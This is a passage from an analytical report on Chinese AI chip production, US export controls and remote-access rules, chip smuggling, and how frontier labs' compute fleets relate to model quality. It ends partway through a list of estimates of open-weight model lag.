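Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, and every chip can exchange data with the others at its full rate of 0.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's rack joins 72 Blackwells at 0.9 terabytes a second each, but each chip's rate drops to 0.1 terabytes a second outside the rack.

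A CloudMatrix has about 300 H100e, compared with 180 for the Nvidia rack, and can hold a much larger model within one fast network. This suits mixture-of-experts models, because each chip can hold and run fewer experts. The messages that carry tokens to their experts are also tiny, so the slower links matter less.

Joining chips across 16 racks takes more power and makes the system more complex. Copper cables can't carry fast signals that far, so Huawei uses optical links, which need transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 14 transceivers per chip, or more than 5,000 in one system. They also found that Nvidia's rack does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt. By Cunningham's figures, a CloudMatrix draws about 550 kilowatts, more than four times as much as the Nvidia rack, for 1.7 times the computing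 capacity. The extra transceivers and switches also add parts that can fail.

Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, at the end of 2026. A system that large can't give every pair of chips a full-speed path. Chips in the same rack of 64 will communicate quickly, while data for distant chips will cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, which doesn't show how fast the data arrives. Software will have to keep most traffic local for the system to work well.

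### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. The 2026 chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship and about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The tightest limit for now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for this year's production shows how much Huawei still depends on it:

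| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips are therefore a version with 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which Huawei designed for the part of inference where the model processes the user's text. The smuggling estimates are the least certain, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

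With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI breaks the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of computing each fits to a gigabyte of it:

| | Usable HBM, Nvidia's lead | Compute per gigabyte, Nvidia's lead | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

Chinese memory makers, led by CXMT, are expanding fast enough to close most of the first gap. The second gap is growing because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

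The speed of each chip depends largely on how many transistors fit on it. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip of late 2028, the Ascend 970, to come close to the peak speed that Nvidia's B200 reached in late 2024.

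Larger dies are harder to make because each is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei used smaller dies in the 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C. That probably raised the share of working chips, but a 950 counts for only about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.8 for its predecessor.

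Huawei's longer-term plan, called LogicFolding, is to stack two layers of processor. Stacking makes the defect problem worse, since both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two large dies. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips.

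Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, including Cambricon, which shipped about 142,000 in 2025, according to Cunningham. These chips use different software and networks from Huawei's, so a developer can't easily combine them with Ascends in one training run, but they can run inference and experiments, which frees the Ascends for training. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model like Kimi K3. That would be between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

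## Export-limited supply: licensed H200s, rented chips abroad and smuggling

Huawei can't make enough chips for China's AI companies, so most of them still want Nvidia's. They can buy the chips that the US lets Nvidia sell in China, rent chips in data centres abroad, or buy smuggled ones. But in November 2026, Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China and the US government set a limit on renting.

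### How the limits moved from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China in October 2022, which cut off the A100 and the H100. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links but kept the arithmetic speed, and sold Chinese buyers the A800 and then the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes three main gaps in the 2022 rules: companies staying just under the thresholds, fixed technical criteria that made workarounds simple, and outright evasion.

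In October 2023, BIS dropped its test of link speed and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A second limit, on TPP relative to the chip's area, stops designers from selling many small, fast chips instead of one large one. The new limits covered the A800 and H800. They also extended to weaker chips and more countries, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

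Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed and a TPP of about 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to let them resume.

The table shows how far the limit swung.

| From | Fastest Nvidia data-centre GPU on legal sale to China | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 0.3 |
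| October 2022 | A800, then H800 | 0.3, then 1 |
| October 2023 | H20 | 0.15 |
| April 2025 | none without a licence | |
| July 2025 | H20 again | 0.15 |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 1 |

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration also issued a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of some models' parameters. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

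### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. In December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

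BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It now reviews each licence application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips on its merits, where before it had in effect presumed that it would refuse. The seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the supply of chips to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The rule also caps sales of each product to China at half the volume sold in the US.

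The 25% charge works as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China. Nvidia pays the tariff when they enter, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains.

Lawmakers immediately criticized the change. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that if Nvidia could sell freely to China's Communist Party, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

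### What the US approved

On 19 November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence records that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's summary, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026).

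The table combines the orders listed by buyer in Mathur and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | | 43,000 |
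| BYD | 4,000 | | 4,000 |
| Other orders | | | about 283,000 |

The number 75,000 appears seven times and seems to be the most one supplier could sell to one buyer. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that Alibaba asked for roughly 950,000 chips and got 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for.

Critics focused on the 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of companies it links to China's military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, calling it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30% of the total. The timing weakens this criticism somewhat, because only Tencent, with 150,000 chips or 17% of the total, was clearly on the list throughout. The Pentagon added the other three in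 February 2026, withdrew them, and restored them in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

### From approval to a working cluster

An approved licence lets a company sell chips but doesn't show that anyone has received them. BIS tables dated 11 May 2026 listed the orders as "Approved, not shipped". By then about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy chips, but none had received any. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

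Nvidia reported in an August filing that the Chinese government was restricting H200 sales. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Beijing had allowed some imports, and several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips.

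| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from the US, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by the US, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 | by 11 May 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November 2026 |
| H200s that Beijing might approve in total | fewer than 200,000 | reported in July 2026 |
| H200s received by each of several firms | about 10,000 | by early November 2026 |

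The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with the other records. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there already need a licence. The AMD orders in the table above total 300,000, which leaves at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips among the May approvals. Either BIS approved more later or the stockpile is a little smaller than reported.

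Nvidia's sales are even further from 600,000. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips. The price range is an assumption, but the unofficial price of an H200 server in China a year earlier works out at about $37,500 per chip. Earlier sales add little, since China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, or the two sources may have overstated it.

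Imported chips still need buildings, power and a network. At Epoch AI's ratio of 69,000 H100s to 100 megawatts, 600,000 H200s would need about 870 megawatts of IT power. That is more than OpenAI's Abilene site has, and about five times what Huawei's Horinger site has.

Even the small deliveries matter for training, though, because 10,000 H200s running for 90 days at 35% utilisation could do somewhat more computation than GPT-4's training used and nearly three times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. The full 75,000 that BIS approved for Alibaba could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, or 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A company would reach these totals only if it put all its H200s in one place and on one job.

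In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. The officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. This split makes technical sense because Huawei's chips come much closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training.

Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips in large numbers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or about $12,000 a card. The limits on TPP apply to each chip, so a buyer can make up for some of the missing speed by using more chips, though this requires more power and more traffic between chips.

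### Why the licensed sales stopped

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia may have halted shipments for political reasons, but Beijing's restrictions had already left it with little to sell in China.

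Huang still wants to sell to China. He argues that a ban shields Chinese chipmakers from competition and pushes them to improve, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry regardless, and that selling it American chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

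The 2026 licences were a poor test of either argument, because both assume that China buys the chips. Huang's depends on Chinese companies getting used to Nvidia hardware, and Beijing has limited imports to prevent that. A few tens of thousands of H200s give Chinese labs a much smaller boost than Amodei had in mind.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting them over the internet. A cloud company buys the servers and installs them in a country such as Malaysia. Because the chips never enter China, the export rules mostly did not restrict this business for years. Many of the providers are neoclouds, young companies that mainly rent out GPUs. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, demand from Chinese technology companies set off a boom in data-centre construction in Malaysia, Singapore,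 Thailand and Indonesia.

The best-known provider is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Chinese firms access to Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export rules, and in late November the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship it controlled goods. Megaspeed says it follows the rules.

It is hard to tell how many GPUs Chinese companies rent, because providers seldom name their tenants. Engadget notes that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year. The volume of rented compute could be large, but this figure can't establish that, because it shows where Nvidia sent its invoices and not where the servers went.

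### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later and applies while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company's nationality depends on where its parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. The rule still applies if the company rents through a middleman.

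The limit equals about 750 H100s, at a TPP of 15,800 each, or the same number of H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with Blackwell. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, it takes fewer GPUs to reach it with each new generation. At the 8-bit speed Nvidia lists for Rubin, fewer than 90 would be enough.

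In 90 days at 35% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three-fifths of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. A Chinese developer could still rent enough to run experiments, fine-tune a model or serve a modest number of users. It would need a provider with a licence to pre-train a frontier model abroad. The rule doesn't forbid larger rentals outright, because BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

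The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share computing work over a network. A developer might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, which would suit inference but be of little use for synchronous training. It is less clear whether a provider's Chinese customers are counted separately or together. National Law Review (2026) describes the limit in terms of access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If customers are counted together, a large data centre would reach the limit after a few small contracts. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the counting method.

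Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- If a data centre abroad begins renting to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, the operator needs a licence for the change of use.
- A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
- Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and a data centre that won't provide enough information counts as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before it ships.

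One exemption lets companies rent any amount of computing for a commercial recommender system, software that chooses which video or product a user sees next, if they use the computing for nothing else and file a notice with BIS.

A separate provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Exporters don't need a licence if the customer has a US parent company, but they must report these sales to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for the chips, but it can't rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to Chinese customers.

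The rule also closes off a way for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made abroad. BIS presumes that a logic chip from an advanced production line is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule removes two of the ways a factory can do this when the designer or its parent is in China, another restricted country, or one of the five countries above, so factories now have to check where both are located.

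### Objections to the rule

The main legal doubt is whether BIS has the power to regulate cloud computing. For nearly twenty years, the US did not treat providing computing power over the internet as an export, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many see as a gap in the agency's authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to close this gap, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

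BIS avoided the problem by regulating the hardware. The licence covers sending chips to a data centre that will rent them out, while the rental itself still does not count as an export. This approach is probably easier to defend legally, since export law has long restricted goods according to their end use. The rule looks easier to challenge when applied to chips that an operator bought legally and installed abroad years ago. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", because they suggest that some providers may have needed licences before the rule existed.

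When a Chinese company rents GPUs in Virginia, no chip leaves the United States, so the data-centre provision, as both legal summaries describe it, does not appear to cover the rental.

Data-centre operators object that they can't comply in time. According to Engadget, one cloud executive told the Financial Times that the 90 days had already begun but the government had not explained how to apply for a licence. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had paused orders in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until the government explained how to get licences. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the pause also covers servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, but that US-owned operators appear to be exempt. For now, the rule is therefore stopping many shipments that it doesn't forbid.

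China objects to the rule's reach beyond US borders. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries argued that the rule broke an understanding between Trump and Xi. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

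Criticism in Washington was mostly about the rule's timing. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, argued that the administration had acted because of the scandal around Huang. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years.

The rule seems inconsistent with the H200 licences. BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba to own and install in China under the January policy, but the November rule bars Alibaba from renting more than about 750 of the same chip from a data centre in Malaysia unless the provider gets a licence. One possible reason is that a sale under the January policy comes with US testing, a volume cap and a 25% charge, while a rental contract abroad came with none of these.

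### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a country where they are legal and then ship them on to China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) defended Nvidia's own conduct more narrowly, saying he believes it has not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He also said he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. This defence rests on what Nvidia believed at the time. The November rule makes that defence harder to use for sales to data centres, because an exporter now has to resolve warning signs before it ships.

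Mast's committee has also raised doubts about the licensed trade, saying that Nvidia's applications included requests to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help deliver chips to Chinese buyers. The accusation comes from one side of a political fight, and the committee's summary doesn't name the companies.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very rough, because smuggling leaves few public traces unless someone is caught. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That is more than the 116,000 H800s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese buyers got legally in the year before the US banned them.

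Prices give another clue. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell in China, cost more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. If those servers also hold eight GPUs, that is about $375,000 per GPU, around nine times the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's chip. (A server's price covers more than its GPUs, so the true markup is a little lower.)

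At the asking price, 10,000 H200s would cost about $1.1 billion, and 10,000 Blackwells about $3.75 billion. A large company could afford that, but few start-ups could. A smuggler would also have to deliver 1,250 matching servers for one cluster of that size. Mixed or incomplete deliveries are more useful for inference and small experiments.

The prices show that supply falls well short of demand, but not how many chips get through. They may have tripled because demand grew, enforcement improved, or both. The prices come from a single person familiar with the market.

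Hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong while sellers on the mainland charged three times the previous year's price. China's own import limits were probably causing more of the shortage than the US rules were. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of the chips had entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, so some of that trade may have evaded Chinese controls on chips that the US had already approved.

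Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help detect smuggled chips, created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and set up a board committee on export controls. Huang told the senators that no company can stop smuggling alone. The November rule should give the government better information, since exporters to the five listed countries must apply for a licence or report the buyer, the destination, the model and the number of chips. BIS could compare those records with what its inspectors find in the data centres.

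The political pressure is likely to continue. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators of both parties questioning Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

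## What separates a flagship lab from a fast follower

Export limits help explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer chips than the American labs, but they don't explain why Meta and xAI, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, trail Anthropic and OpenAI, or why the French company Mistral trails Moonshot. The table compares the main cases.

| Model | Developer | Released | Chips in the run | H100e | Final-run FLOP |
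|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100 | 7,900 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | July 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 16,400 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 2,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 100,000 to 200,000 H100-class | 100,000 to 200,000 | 3.2 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | up to 200,000 H100 and H200 | up to 200,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
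| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | not published | | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | more than 50,000 Chinese chips | about 20,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | not published | | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | not published | | 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | October 2026 | 42,000 to 120,000 Blackwells | 105,000 to 300,000 | not published |

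Most of the FLOP figures are outside estimates, and the Chinese ones cover only pre-training. The chip range for Muse Wonder is a guess based on how often Meta's jobs failed.

Few developers use nearly as much compute as the largest training run of the time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that since 2010, typically about three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Kimi K3 used about 4% as much training compute as Grok 4.

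### Estimates for the largest models of 2026

No leading lab has published the training compute of its 2026 models. Outside estimates put the pre-training of Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be of similar size. These estimates start from how much power a lab could devote to one run. In late 2025 the biggest labs each had one to two gigawatts in total. If one of them used 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100e, on a single three-month run at 40% of the chips' 8-bit peak, the run would total about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

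The 40% utilization figure looks optimistic. Llama 3's training ran at about 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak, and the estimates for Grok 4 imply 29%. At those rates, the same chips would do 6 × 10²⁶ or 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively.

Model size gives another rough check. Liang reportedly put the largest models at about 800 billion active parameters, while the estimate for Mythos 5 assumes 1.3 trillion. Assuming 120 training tokens per active parameter, training would take 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, respectively. A range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ covers both methods. The lower end is no larger than Grok 4's training compute, and the upper end is about 60 times Kimi K3's.

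### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five American labs at the end of 2025 but does not yet cover Chinese labs.

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chip counts by assuming that OpenAI's cloud providers installed Nvidia's products in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. That gives 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025.

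The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab rather than to advertising, cloud customers and other uses.

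The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, can be used to compare labs' fleets with the quality of their models. It combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model first, with 65 points. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with 62 points, five more than a predecessor.

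| Lab | Fleet, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Largest site, November 2026 (H100e) | Best known score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Abilene, 1,019,000 | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Pryor, 637,000 | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | New Carlisle, 818,000 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
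| Meta | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Prometheus, 770,000 | 44 (Muse Wonder) |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Colossus 2, 1,475,000 | below Claude Opus 5.5's 59, judging by Musk's remarks |

Fleet size best distinguishes the leading labs from the others. The three labs with the largest fleets at the end of 2025 had the three best models a year later. The size of a lab's largest site is a poor guide, because xAI's is the biggest among the five labs and Google's is the smallest. The size of the final training run is also a poor guide. Grok 4 had the largest known run of mid-2025 but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

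Five labs are a small sample, though, and the ranges for the top four overlap. Fleet size also doesn't predict the order of the top three, perhaps partly because labs divide their chips differently. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and serving users, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on R&D. If those shares applied to their year-end fleets, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for R&D and Anthropic had at least 600,000, a smaller gap than the one between their total fleets.

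Even these fleets are a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five labs together used between a third and a half.

### Why the final run is a small part of the total

Most of a lab's R&D compute goes to experiments. Researchers train many small models to test new architectures, data mixes and training methods, and most of these tests never lead to a product. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found this pattern at OpenAI and at two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax.

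If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e and supplied 7.9 billion H100e-hours over the year, half of them for R&D. A 90-day run on 200,000 H100s, enough to train a model of Grok 4's size, takes 432 million H100-hours, or 11% of the R&D total. A lab with that much compute could do two such runs in a year and still use about four-fifths of its R&D compute for other work.

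The final run's share is larger when measured in FLOP instead of chip time or money, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and while researchers fix bugs. If the final run takes a fifth of the chip time and experiments run at half its utilisation, the final run accounts for a third of the FLOP. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 1.2 to 4 times the final run is lower still, because it counts only the work on a single model, not the lab's general research.

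Followers can spend less on experiments because leaders have already shown which methods work. Comparing only final training runs leaves out this saving, which makes followers look less efficient than they are, but it also leaves out the experiments they did run, which makes them look more efficient.

### Why GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Neither model's total compute is public.

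One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. At 35% of peak 16-bit throughput, completing 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days takes about 370,000 H100s, nearly all of the 386,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI now estimates OpenAI had at that time. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for serving users.

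The other reason was that post-training had become more cost-effective. GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, and You believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was producing similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI could release a better model by the summer of 2025 with less pre-training, or wait about another year for the chips needed for a much larger run.

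The shift was temporary. Labs were increasing post-training compute so fast that its cost was approaching that of pre-training. The first 10²⁷ FLOP run was expected in 2027, but if the upper estimates for Mythos 5 are right, it came a year earlier.

### How far behind the followers are

A follower's lag is usually measured as the time between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower matching it. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the results also show roughly how far the main Chinese followers trail.

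*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Counted from Moonshot's announcement 12 days before the release, the lag was about 52 days. The lag at release was 95 days for Kimi K3, in the summer, and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025.

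Other estimates are longer:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete.
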